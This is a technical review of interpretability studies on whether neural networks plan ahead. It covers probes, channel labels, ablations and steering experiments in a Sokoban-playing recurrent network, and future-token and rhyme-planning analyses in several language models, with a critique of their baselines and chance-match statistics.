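Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used supervised probes to look for plans in a network that plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. The network learned by trial and error and has no built-in model of the game. For each square, the researchers trained the probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible labels were up, down, left, right and never.

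They trained linear probes to predict the answers from the network's activity at that square, or at the 3 × 3 patch around it. Their baseline was the same kind of probe applied to the raw board. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the five answers, worked out from the figures they report for the network's last layer:

| Prediction | Input to the probe | One square | 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
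| Agent's next approach | Network activity | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| | Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | Network activity | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| | Raw board | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The single-square baseline is very weak. A square has only seven possible states, such as wall, empty or box, so the probe can give at most seven different predictions, and it scored zero for three of the four directions. The network's activity at a square, by contrast, has already combined information from the rest of the board. The 3 × 3 baseline is fairer and scores about twice as high. When the researchers tried 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 patches, the extra squares again helped the baseline much more than the probes on the network. But all these baselines are linear, so the remaining gap shows that the network has computed something a linear probe can't get from the nearby board, which could be a plan or a set of good rules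 of thumb.

Another of their experiments is better evidence against persistence. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 rounds of computation on an unchanging board. The probes' predictions became more accurate over these rounds. A predictor that used only the board would give the same answer every time, so the improvement must come from the network's own computation. Part of the improvement may only reflect information about the board spreading from square to square, but the network also solved more levels with this extra time. In levels where a careless first push blocks a corridor, the network needed more time when the corridor was longer, as expected if it searches back from the far end.

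Bush and colleagues also probed snapshots from the first 50 million of the network's 250 million training steps. The probes' accuracy rose mostly near the start, at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra thinking time. This suggests that the architecture alone doesn't provide the information, although a network that plays better may also be easier to predict.

Probes trained on a whole layer's activity to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The network seems to represent where the agent and boxes will go but not when. A search that compares components with actions at fixed lags could therefore miss a plan that the network does represent.

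### Ordinary text and rhymes

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had language models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families continue 1,200 passages of ordinary text. They trained linear probes to predict the token (a word or part of a word) that would come k places later. Accuracy fell steadily as k increased. At eight tokens, it overlapped the accuracy of a baseline that used only token frequency, in every layer of all three models tested. Any persistence that a linear probe could detect in ordinary text had therefore faded by that distance.

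The models then completed rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "fright", for example, a model might end the second line with "night". The probes predicted this final word from the model's activity at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average. They did far better than the eight-token probes on ordinary text. In the largest models, they also did better than probes at the first word of the second line, so the information was concentrated at the line break.

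The frequency baseline is too weak for this task. The word "fright" in the prompt greatly narrows the possible rhymes, so a fairer baseline would predict the final word from the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the line break may collect information about the rhyme that the model never uses.

To test whether the models used the rhyme information at the line break, researchers replaced the activity there with activity from a prompt that had a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line switched to the new rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, it switched 63% of the time at the best layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never switched, even when they replaced the activity in every layer at once. Replacing the activity at the last word of the first line worked well in both. These two models evidently went back to the rhyme word when they needed it, although a probe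 could predict the rhyme from the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is uncertain (95% interval 48% to 78%), but the difference between the models is clear.

### Whether decodable content is a plan

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that simple probes on a language model's activity at the prompt could predict properties of the whole response, such as its length, the characters in a story or the final answer to a multiple-choice question. From this, they concluded that the models plan their responses.

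Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reject the inference that a model is planning if a probe can predict its future tokens. They imagine a model that always outputs the same token, and another that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many future tokens in both cases, but neither task requires a plan. A frequency baseline would show that the first model's tokens are predictable without one, but the second model would need a baseline that adds two to the present number for each step ahead.

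For ordinary text, there is a similar explanation that doesn't involve planning. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes pre-caching, in which a model prepares information specifically for later tokens, from "breadcrumbs", in which information computed for the next token also happens to be useful later. Breadcrumbs are a form of persistence because they depend on nearby tokens requiring similar information. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in the small model GPT-2 but more in larger models.

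*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a test on the language model Gemma 2. A linear map trained to predict tokens up to five places ahead relied less on features that seemed to be pre-cached than on features that directly helped predict the next token. The paper calls this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about what usually makes ordinary text predictable, but a model could still plan on the rare occasions when planning helps, as with rhymes.

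Hanna and Ameisen also repeated one of Dong and colleagues' experiments. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe used the activity at the end of the prompt to predict which of four common animals would appear. Its F1 score was 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer of Llama-3 8B, compared with about 0.25 for guessing among four equally common animals. They then replaced the activity at that position, in all layers, with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually its choice didn't change. The first sentence probably influenced both the activity and the choice of animal, so the activity could predict the choice without causing it.

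An intervention can distinguish these cases because it changes the activity but not the observation. If the later event changes too, the network was using that activity, or at least can use it. Bush and colleagues tested this in Sokoban levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions for "never" along the short route and for the first move of the long one. When they changed the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% when they added random directions of similar size. For the route of a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Because random changes alone sometimes sent the agent along the long route, interventions need baselines too.

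A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a plan spread over several positions in the text could survive the replacement of one. Hanna and Ameisen accept that they might have needed to change more features to redirect the choice of animal. Such experiments are much harder with brain recordings, but Antonello (2026) argues in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* that correlations alone can't settle whether the brain predicts words.

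Even a successful intervention may not show planning in a strong sense. Hanna and Ameisen count a word as planned only if its representation causes the model both to produce the word later and to choose earlier words that prepare for it. They give the example of a model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent it from saying "Austin". But the model could choose "is" without knowing which city comes next, so the representation would meet only the first requirement.

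## A search in practice: channels and dictionary features in a Sokoban-playing network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used trial and error to train a recurrent network to play the game. The network has the same type of architecture as the one Bush and colleagues studied with supervised probes. Each level is a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes and walls along every edge.

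The network has three layers of 32 channels and runs through the layers three times before each move. Each channel contains one number for every square of the board, so a researcher can compare that number with what later happens on the square. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) matched the 96 channels with future moves, first by hand and then with an automatic method.

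### Sorting the channels by hand

The researchers inspected every channel and sorted them into seven groups:

| Group | What the channels seem to represent | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in several directions | 29 |
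| Grid next action | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The next move, at every square | 4 |
| Entity | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unclear | 21 |

They call the first three groups path channels, so there are 59 path channels and 37 others. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues explain in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), the conference version of the paper, that high activation at a square means that if a box is there, the agent will push it in the channel's direction.

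The split between the 59 and the 37 depends partly on judgement. For example, the researchers put channel 17 of the last layer in the combined-path group, but they describe it in their informal notes as mostly marking targets and, more weakly, future box positions. In the earlier paper, the same channel matched the target squares with an F1 of 97.8%. Targets never move, so this channel mostly represents something other than a plan.

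A regression check also blurs the line. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activity at a square from five features of the board and twelve features of future moves. They then compared the predictions with those of a regression that used only the board. The average correlations between predicted and actual activity were:

| Group | Board and future moves | Board only |
|---|---|---|
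| Box movement | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Agent movement and next action | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Combined path | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Entity | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| No label | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Future moves improve the prediction greatly for the box-movement channels and very little for the entity channels, as the labels imply. But they improve it by about 0.25 for both the unlabelled and the combined-path channels, so by this measure the two groups are equally related to future moves. The paper's text gives the board-only correlations as below 20% for all channels, which contradicts its table of averages. The board-only regression is also a weak baseline, because it uses one square at a time, like Bush and colleagues' single-square probe on the raw board.

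### The automatic method and its search family

The automatic method scores each channel against eight events, a future move by either a box or the agent in each of the four directions. The score is the AUC, which measures how well the channel separates squares where the event will happen from squares where it won't.

The method also tries both signs and several spatial offsets for each channel, because some channels signal a move with negative activity and others are displaced. Channel 17 of the second layer, for instance, becomes negative at squares from which the agent will push a box down, while the activity of one box-right channel appears one square to the left of where it belongs. The method labels a channel if its best AUC across these signs and offsets is above 0.95. Short-term labels cover moves up to 10 steps ahead, and long-term labels cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead.

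The description of the method doesn't give the number of offsets. For the regression check, however, the researchers shifted the features by up to two squares in each direction, which gives 25 offsets. If the automatic method uses the same range, the search family at one lag has

96 channels × 8 events × 25 offsets × 2 signs = 38,400 scores.

With only the nine offsets within one square, it would have 13,824. Scoring 50 lags separately with 25 offsets would bring the total to 1.92 million.

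The offsets look real. In the regression check, 94 of the 96 channels had a best offset of 0 or −1 along each axis, only four of the 25 possible offsets. If noise had determined the best offset, the channels would have spread over more of the range and been displaced about equally often in either direction. The cause may be the first two layers, whose filters are four squares wide and so have no central square. A later search could try just these four offsets, which would cut the search family to about a sixth of its size.

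### Could luck produce an AUC of 0.95?

The best of tens of thousands of chance scores can be high, so the question is how much data it would take to keep it below 0.95. When squares without the event vastly outnumber squares with it, the AUC is simply the average percentile of the event squares among the others. For an unrelated channel, every percentile is equally likely. The probability that n independent percentiles average more than 0.95 is

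(n/20)ⁿ / n!, for n up to 20.

With five independent pushes, this probability is about one in 120,000, so a search of 38,400 scores would produce a false label roughly a quarter of the time. With ten, it is about one in 3.7 billion, so even the search over 50 lags would produce a false label only about once in 2,000 attempts.

Pushes in one game are not independent, because a box often moves several squares in a row, so it is safer to count games than pushes. Unless they say otherwise, the researchers use a set of medium-difficulty levels that contains 50,000 games. A few hundred of these games would be more than enough to rule out luck, however the researchers searched. In the running example, by contrast, 2,000 slowly changing steps were equivalent to only about 100 independent observations.

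### Could the board produce it?

A high AUC may still have little to do with planning, because most squares are easy to rule out. The 36 squares at the edge are walls, so no push can start there. If the score covers all 100 squares, a channel that only distinguished the edge from the interior would have an AUC of about 0.68 for every kind of push.

A channel that marked the boxes would do much better, because the next push always starts from a square with a box on it and only four squares in 100 have one. It would be active at every square where a push to the right comes next and at about 4% of the other squares, so its AUC would be 0.96 + 0.04/2 = 0.98. This is above the threshold even though the channel contains no information about the future. Leaving out the edge squares would lower the AUC only to about 0.97.

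Two facts limit the problem. A box detector would score about equally well for all four directions, so a channel that scores above 0.95 for one direction and much lower for the others must represent something else. A box detector's score would also fall at longer lags, because many later pushes start from squares that don't have a box on them yet. The problem is therefore most serious for short-term labels. Comparing the four directions would largely solve it, as would counting only pushes in other directions as non-events.

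### What the horizon labels mean

The researchers report that the short-term channels predict box moves over the next 10 steps with an AUC above 0.95, and that the long-term channels approach or exceed that AUC for later moves. Together, the channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead. This is evidence that the network represents moves far in advance, but it doesn't show that a channel represents when a move will happen.

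Suppose a channel marks every square from which the agent will push a box right at any later point in the game. If there are four such squares, the channel's AUC for a push exactly 30 steps later is about 0.98, because only three of the other 99 squares are marked. The AUC is the same for a push 5 or 45 steps later. If there are twelve such squares, the AUC falls to 0.94, below the threshold. A channel with no information about timing could therefore qualify at every lag or at none, depending on how long the plans are. A rule that separates short-term from long-term channels needs to cover channels that qualify as both.

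The scores at long lags probably also come mainly from longer games, because the median solution in the easier set of training levels is only 30 moves long.

Better evidence for two kinds of channel comes from squares that boxes cross twice in different directions. Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the activity at squares where the agent pushed one box right and later pushed a box down. The long-term channels for "down" were active well before the first push, while the short-term ones became active only after it. The researchers traced this to the connections between channels. Until the push to the right happens, the short-term channel for "right" suppresses the short-term channel for "down". After the push, the suppression ends and the signal from the long-term channel gets through. The comparison doesn't depend on the 0.95 threshold, and a channel that only tracked the present board would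 not be expected to show this pattern. On average, long-term activity decreased after the first push for every direction except up.

The two kinds of channel also responded differently to an intervention. When a planned path runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the plan. In 512 levels, the researchers found cases where a square's activity fell by more than half next to a square with negative activity, and they changed the negative value to a positive one. This prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower because those channels also use negative activity to choose between directions. Both experiments suggest that the distinction between long-term and short-term channels is real, though they don't show that the boundary is at 10 steps.

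### Agreement with the hand labels and four more networks

The researchers labelled 38 channels by hand as box-movement, agent-movement or next-action channels, and the automatic method had an F1 of 73.7% against these labels. If the automatic method had also labelled 38 channels, this would mean that 28 labels matched and 10 from each method did not. That is far better than chance, since a channel can have any of several directions and roles, but with that many mismatches the counts could still change considerably.

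The hand labels are also not an independent standard, because the same group wrote both sets of rules after studying the same network. The threshold of 0.95 suits channels that the researchers already knew scored above it. New networks are a better test of the method, and the researchers applied it to four more, trained from different random seeds. Their table lists the number of channels of each kind in all five networks.

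For the original network, the counts in this table of five networks differ from those in the table of hand labels. The researchers labelled four grid next-action channels and eight individual long-term channels by hand, but this table lists three and five, respectively. The network's row is labelled "Manual" and carries the name bkynosqi, which the public repository *Trained learned planners* uses for the main network. But the row's next-action counts match those the paper's text gives for the automatic method. Most likely, "Manual" refers to the network that the researchers had labelled by hand, and the counts in the row are automatic.

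If so, changing the method alone removes a quarter of the grid next-action channels and three of the eight long-term ones. Differences of this size between two training seeds would therefore not show that the networks plan differently, since channels with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.96 are counted differently even if they do the same job. Counts at other thresholds, such as 0.90 and 0.98, would help. Showing that the channels play the same role in each network would also require repeating the ablations and interventions, which the researchers ran on the network they had labelled by hand.

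### Removing the channels' memory

The ablation tests whether the path channels store the plan from one step to the next. The researchers removed only what the channels had carried over from earlier steps, because setting the channels to zero would also have destroyed the calculations for the current move. They ran the network on the previous board from an empty starting state and copied the resulting activity into the chosen channels, which then contained only what the network could compute in a single step.

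| Channels that lost their memory | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The random selection controls for the number of channels, since removing the memory of 59 could do more damage than removing that of 37 for that reason alone. With equal numbers, removing the path channels' memory has about four times the effect. Removing the other channels' memory still has some effect, so the network may remember more than the plan, or some of those channels may be path channels.

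This result supports the broad division into path channels and others, but it provides little evidence that the individual labels are correct. The drop could be just as large if every "left" channel had been mislabeled "right", or every short-term channel "long-term".

### Changing the next move

The interventions test the directions. The researchers collected 10,000 moves and changed the channels according to their labels, to make the agent choose a different move. The success rates, with the researchers' margins of error, were:

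| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Direction of a supervised probe for box moves | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Direction of a supervised probe for agent moves | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

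The near-perfect scores of the next-action channels are unsurprising, because the network's output stage computes the next move from them. The box-movement channels scored slightly higher than a probe trained for the purpose, which is more informative because it shows that the labels identify activity the network uses to choose its moves. The agent-movement channels did worse, which the researchers attribute to including moments when the agent was pushing a box, since these channels have little influence then.

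However, an intervention counted as a success if it produced any of the alternative moves. The earlier paper introduced this measure because the network often does not make a push that would ruin the level. That paper tried all three alternatives and reported both the average and the best case, which for the box probe were 43.7% and 77.8%. Choosing the best of three is another small search, and it raises the success rate expected by chance. If an intervention only made the network move at random, each alternative would succeed a quarter of the time, and at least one of the three would succeed 58% of the time.

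Scrambling is a realistic concern because strong interventions in the earlier paper sometimes made the agent act at random. The 86.3% for box-movement channels is well above 58%, but the 53.2% for agent-movement channels is below it, so it is weak evidence for their labels. Testing random changes of the same size, which Bush and colleagues used as a control, would show how much of each score comes from disruption.

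These interventions also show only that the channels for a direction can cause the agent's next move to be in that direction. They don't test whether activity at a distant square causes a push there 30 steps later.

### Comparing channels with dictionary features

In the earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find cleaner components than the raw channels. They trained the autoencoders on the 32 channel values that each layer has at a square, using dictionaries of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 features (16, 32 or 64 times the number of channels). They also tried four limits on how many features could be active at once and five learning rates, for a total of 60 settings per layer. They kept dictionaries that explained more than 90% of the variance in the activity and had features they judged by eye to be interpretable.

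In the last layer, they found a feature for each of the agent's four possible next moves. They then noticed that single channels already represented the same things. These were the four channels that the later paper calls pooled next-action channels. The table gives the F1 scores in per cent, with those of a supervised linear probe for comparison:

| Next move | Single channel | Dictionary feature | Linear probe |
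|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 91.7 | 84.1 | 91.7 |
| Down | 88.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Left | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Right | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |

The dictionary features scored 5.9 points lower than the channels on average, and the researchers concluded that the sparse autoencoders had made interpretation worse in this case. The probe could combine all the channels but scored barely higher than the best single channel, so there was little to gain from recombining them in a dictionary.

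Across the 60 settings, the dictionaries for one layer had 71,680 features in total, compared with 32 channels. Any selection bias should therefore favour the dictionaries, which makes the channels' better result more convincing. However, the researchers chose the dictionaries by eye, and another of the 60 might have had better features for these moves.

Part of the gap may also come from the cut-off between active and inactive used to compute F1. The feature for "left" had higher precision than the channel (96.1% compared with 85.5%) but lower recall (63.2% compared with 84.6%). The dictionary allowed only eight active features per square, so a feature could be zero because eight others were stronger. AUC doesn't require a cut-off, but a feature that is often exactly zero would still lose some information about the next move.

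The difference nearly disappeared for features of the present board. The channel and the dictionary feature scored 97.8% and 98.0% for targets, 92.8% and 90.7% for unsolved boxes and targets, and 93.0% and 91.6% for solved targets.

The comparison covers only the next move, so it doesn't show whether a dictionary could separate a plan for the next 10 steps from one for the next 50. The later paper lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that did not work well on this network, but gives no scores for them.

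### Controls that are missing

The two papers include several of the controls described in earlier sections. The researchers compared the channels with a board-only regression, matched the number of channels in the ablation, intervened on the network and applied the automatic method to other training seeds. They do not report the following checks on the automatic labels:

| Missing control | What it would test |
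|---|---|
| Pairing the activity from one level with the moves from another and repeating the whole search | How high the AUC can get from features common to all levels, such as the walls at the edge |
| Choosing the offset, sign and label on some levels and scoring them on others | How much of the AUC comes from choosing the best match, which is probably very little with this many levels |
| Scoring a predictor that uses the board around each square by AUC | Whether box positions and nearby walls are enough to exceed 0.95 |
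| Running the same search at negative lags | Whether the channels match past moves as well as future ones |
| Running the same search on an untrained network | How much of the match comes from the architecture alone |

The board-only predictor would be the most useful check, because a simple box detector can exceed the threshold at short lags. Negative lags matter less here. The researchers found that path channels switch off at a square once the agent has made the planned move, so these channels are unlikely to be records of the past. Since *Trained learned planners* includes the trained networks, probes and sparse autoencoders, other researchers could run all five checks without training anything new.

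## A search in practice: future-token features in language models

To look for plans in a language model, a researcher could score every dictionary feature against every later token at many lags, as in the running example. A quicker method is to check which tokens in the model's vocabulary each feature's output direction makes more likely. If a feature promotes "rabbit" and the model writes "rabbit" six tokens later, the researcher can match the two without computing any correlation over time.

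### Reading a feature through the vocabulary

At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers to which every layer adds. After the last layer, it compares this list with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest dot products become the most likely to come next. The table of stored vectors is called the unembedding matrix. The same comparison works for a single feature. If d is the feature's output direction and u(v) is the stored vector for token v, the feature's score for that token is

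score(v) = d · u(v),

and the feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores. EleutherAI, a research group, describes this as equivalent to the logit lens, a method that reads a model's intermediate activity as if it were the final output. Some newer lenses first fit a transformation to a collection of texts, and *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) warns that the choice of texts can affect which tokens such a lens predicts. The plain version has nothing to fit.

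Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, show a feature of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B whose top ten tokens include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Most features have no clear theme. Liu and Deng counted a list as coherent if its tokens had similar spellings and vectors and the feature strongly favoured a few tokens. About 24% of the features in the smaller Gemma-2-2B met these criteria, though this figure depends on cut-offs they set partly by inspection.

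They also removed coherent features one at a time in two larger models and measured how much the score of the feature's top token changed. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of the same size active at the same position. A coherent list is therefore a good guide to a feature's effect on the next token.

It is a weaker guide to later tokens. A feature's list is the same wherever the feature is active, so it contains no lag. The researcher supplies the timing by noting where the feature was active and where the token later appeared. A wide search can inflate this kind of match, although autocorrelation can't.

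### A method for detecting plans in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, built a search of this kind for Gemma-2-2B. They used sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features in each of the model's 26 layers. For each token that the model is about to write, the method has five steps:

1. Circuit discovery. Find a set of features that accounts for the next token. The method counts a feature separately at each position, so the units are triples of layer, feature and position. It adds the triples with the largest estimated effects until the set recovers at least 60% of the prediction with all other triples set to zero. This takes 20,000 to 30,000 triples.
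2. Future-token filter. Keep a triple only if its feature's top-ranked tokens (the top ten in the paper's examples) include any token that the model goes on to write after the next one.
3. Grouping. Combine the triples that promote the same later token into a cluster, with about 50 triples on average.
4. Steering. Subtract the cluster's directions from the model's activity and let the model write again. The cluster passes if the next token changes, at least one token before the later token changes, and the later token disappears from the output.
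5. Earliest position. Work backwards through the cluster to find the earliest triple that still passes the steering test.

A feature that passes both the filter and the steering test counts as planning. If a feature promotes the later token but affects it only at the position just before that token, it counts as improvisation.

The paper counts about 4.2 × 10⁶ possible triples for a 100-token text, but 26 layers × 16,000 features × 100 positions is about 4.2 × 10⁷. Circuit discovery therefore shrinks the search by a factor of about 1,700, not the printed 150. Most of this reduction is automatic, because most features are inactive at any given position. According to the paper's appendix, 32 features are active per layer and position, which makes only 83,200 active triples. A circuit of 25,000 triples would keep about 30% of them.

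The limit of 32 also conflicts with the paper's definition of a cluster as a set of triples with the same layer, position and later token. Under that definition, no cluster could have more than 32 members, but the average is 50. The clusters probably span several positions, as the last step of the method also implies.

### How many features match by chance

Nainani and colleagues don't estimate how many triples would pass the filter by luck, but a rough calculation is possible. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, according to Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*. Suppose the model goes on to write 100 different tokens, and each feature's top ten are a random draw from the vocabulary. The probability that a list contains at least one of the 100 is

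1 − (1 − 100/256,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.4%.

About 100 of 25,000 triples would therefore pass by chance. This number is proportional to how much text follows, so if only ten different tokens remain, as in some of the paper's examples, about 10 triples would pass.

For any one later token, the same calculation gives about one triple in the whole circuit. Clusters of 50 are far too large to come from purely random lists, but they could arise without planning if some tokens appear in many more lists than others. To reach 50, a token would have to be in the top ten of 0.2% of the features, which is about 50 times the average.

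That is plausible for a common token such as "1" or "for". Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, examined the ten next tokens that five language models rated most likely for each of 50,000 snippets of text. In every model and data set, at least one token was in the top ten for more than 10,000 snippets. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the average token would be in the top ten for only ten snippets. The tokens that appeared most often were line breaks, commas and words like "the" and "and". These results concern a model's predictions, not the directions of single features, so they show only how uneven such lists can be.

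Common tokens are also more likely to appear in the text that follows. Almost any Python function contains a "1" or a "for", so a feature that promotes one of them will match almost any solution. The features in a circuit are also not a random sample of the dictionary, since many are active because the prompt is about Python. A feature for Python loops may well promote "for" regardless of what the model is going to write. As with persistence, the topic of the prompt predicts both the feature and the later token.

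Finally, a feature that is active at 40 positions counts as 40 triples, so if its list contains a later token by chance, that match counts 40 times.

A researcher could measure all these effects together by taking the circuit from one programming task and counting how many of its triples promote a token from the solution to a different task. This keeps the features, their lists and the Python vocabulary, and breaks only the link with the original solution, like swapping whole games in a permutation test. With 60 tasks, each circuit has 59 other solutions for comparison, preferably adjusted for length. A token such as "sort" would rarely match the wrong task, whereas "1" would often match. Nainani and colleagues report no such comparison.

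### What the steering test removes

The steering test should eliminate many chance matches. Suppose a feature marks the end of a comment and has "sort" in its top ten by chance. Subtracting it might spoil the formatting, but there is no particular reason to expect the model to stop sorting.

One of the paper's examples is convincing for this reason. The task is to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, and the model starts its solution with "digits.sort()". Just before it writes "digits", a cluster in layer 17 promotes "sort", a word that isn't in the prompt. When the researchers subtracted the cluster, the model wrote a coherent program that looked for the largest single digit instead. Although the planned word is only a few tokens away, the change in the program is specific to the plan.

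Other passes are less informative because the three conditions overlap. In another task, the model sorts a list of pairs by their second element. Its solution follows "sorted(marks" with a comma and an instruction containing "1", the index of the second element. After steering, the model wrote a closing bracket instead and stopped. This necessarily removed the "1" too, so any feature that favoured adding an instruction would have passed.

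The researchers also tried a range of steering strengths and accepted a cluster if any strength worked, which gives each cluster several chances to pass. A suitable control would be to steer with random clusters of active features, matched in number and size, and count how many pass. They don't report this control, which would take a lot of computing, since steering took about 240 of the project's 250 hours of GPU time.

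A "can't say" category covers two kinds of doubtful match. In the first, the later token is already in the prompt. In one task a cluster for "for" passed both tests, but the prompt contained "for", so the feature may only have reflected the prompt. In the second, steering makes the output collapse. For example, subtracting a cluster for the minus sign produced a long run of quotation marks. Any later token would disappear from such an output, so its disappearance isn't evidence for or against a plan.

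These exclusions remove some of the most common tokens, but only when they are in the prompt. The paper's two other detailed planning examples are for "1" and "2", which were not in the prompt, so they were not excluded. Nainani and colleagues also found features that passed both tests even though only one of their top ten tokens appeared later and the rest seemed unrelated to the task. They suggest that these features have several meanings, but a chance match would look the same. Using only the top token instead of the top ten would reduce the expected number of chance matches from about 100 to 10.

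### No plan for the couplet, mixed results on code

Researchers had previously reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the ending from "a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit".

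Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the same line, and the model produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both criteria at any point in that line. They also inspected the circuit for "habit" by hand. It contained features for sounds and for compulsion ("had to grab", "must"), but the features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last token. They concluded that the model had improvised the rhyme.

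This negative result depends on the kind of plan that the filter can detect. A model might settle on a sound at the end of the first line and choose the word later. Maar and colleagues tested for this in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Gemma 2 family. They took the average activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at the end of a new first line. In every model, this changed the rhyme of the second line, and usually some of the words leading up to the rhyme. Steering towards a particular word was much less effective. In Gemma-2-9B, it changed the probability of ending on "light" or "night" by at most 20 percentage points.

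They also found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature was usually active at the line break after the first line, where a plan would be useful, but not after the second, where the rhyme is complete. A feature that represents a sound may promote many words with that ending, so the word the model eventually writes may not be among the feature's top ten promoted tokens.

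For the programming tasks, Nainani and colleagues used the first 60 problems from a standard set that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. They could label only 24 of the 60, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The model sometimes switched between the two from one token to the next. They found no rule for when it planned.

They then gave the 24 tasks to the base model, the version before instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If the labels were unrelated to difficulty, all six failures would fall among the planning tasks only about 1% of the time. This is some evidence that the labels reflect a real difference. But planning tasks may simply have longer or less familiar solutions, which would give the method more tokens to match and the base model more chances to fail.

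### How the earliest position lengthens the horizon

The last step of the method is to find the earliest triple that passes, which exaggerates the horizon if an early triple passes by accident. Suppose a cluster includes five accidental triples at random positions in a text of 180 tokens. The earliest will be near position 30 on average. If it passes the steering test, the plan will appear to begin there, even if the genuine members of the cluster are all near the end of the text.

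One of the paper's examples seems to be such a case. The task is to write a function for the nth tetrahedral number, and the model's solution is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues report that the model is already planning the "2" in this formula at the word "find" near the start of the prompt, 162 tokens before the formula begins. But up to that word, the prompt contains only a statement that the model is a Python expert and the beginning of a request for a function, not what the function should find. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activity at "find" can't contain any information about tetrahedral numbers and would be identical for any other task with the same opening. Steering at "find" can still change the solution because later positions draw on earlier ones, so such a change isn't evidence of look-ahead.

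The paper's appendix adds to the doubt by listing the steered token for this task as "1" instead of "2". This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the case should have failed, because "1" appears in both the prompt and the steered output.

The earliest matches for both "1" and "2" are in the model's first layer, where promoted tokens are especially hard to interpret. Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens in and write them out, so a feature that only recognises a word can also appear to promote it. Liu and Deng found many coherent lists in Gemma's earliest layers but almost none in those of Llama-3.1-8B, which uses separate matrices.

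A simple check would catch the worst errors: cutting the prompt where the plan supposedly starts and testing whether the text up to that point could determine the planned token. That text couldn't determine "find", but it could determine the "1" in the sorting task because it already specified sorting by the second value.

### Planning features in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen, who argue that decoding a future token doesn't establish planning, ran a narrower search. They gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected ending is "an accountant", so a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. They knew in advance the planned word, the position to examine and the effect a plan should have.

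Hanna and Ameisen's components were transcoder features, 163,840 per layer. An automatic rule counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or its beginning, or had the planned word in at least 5 of the 10 texts that activated it most. The second of these alternatives uses what the feature responds to instead of what it promotes. They report that the rule selected features similar to those found by a manual search.

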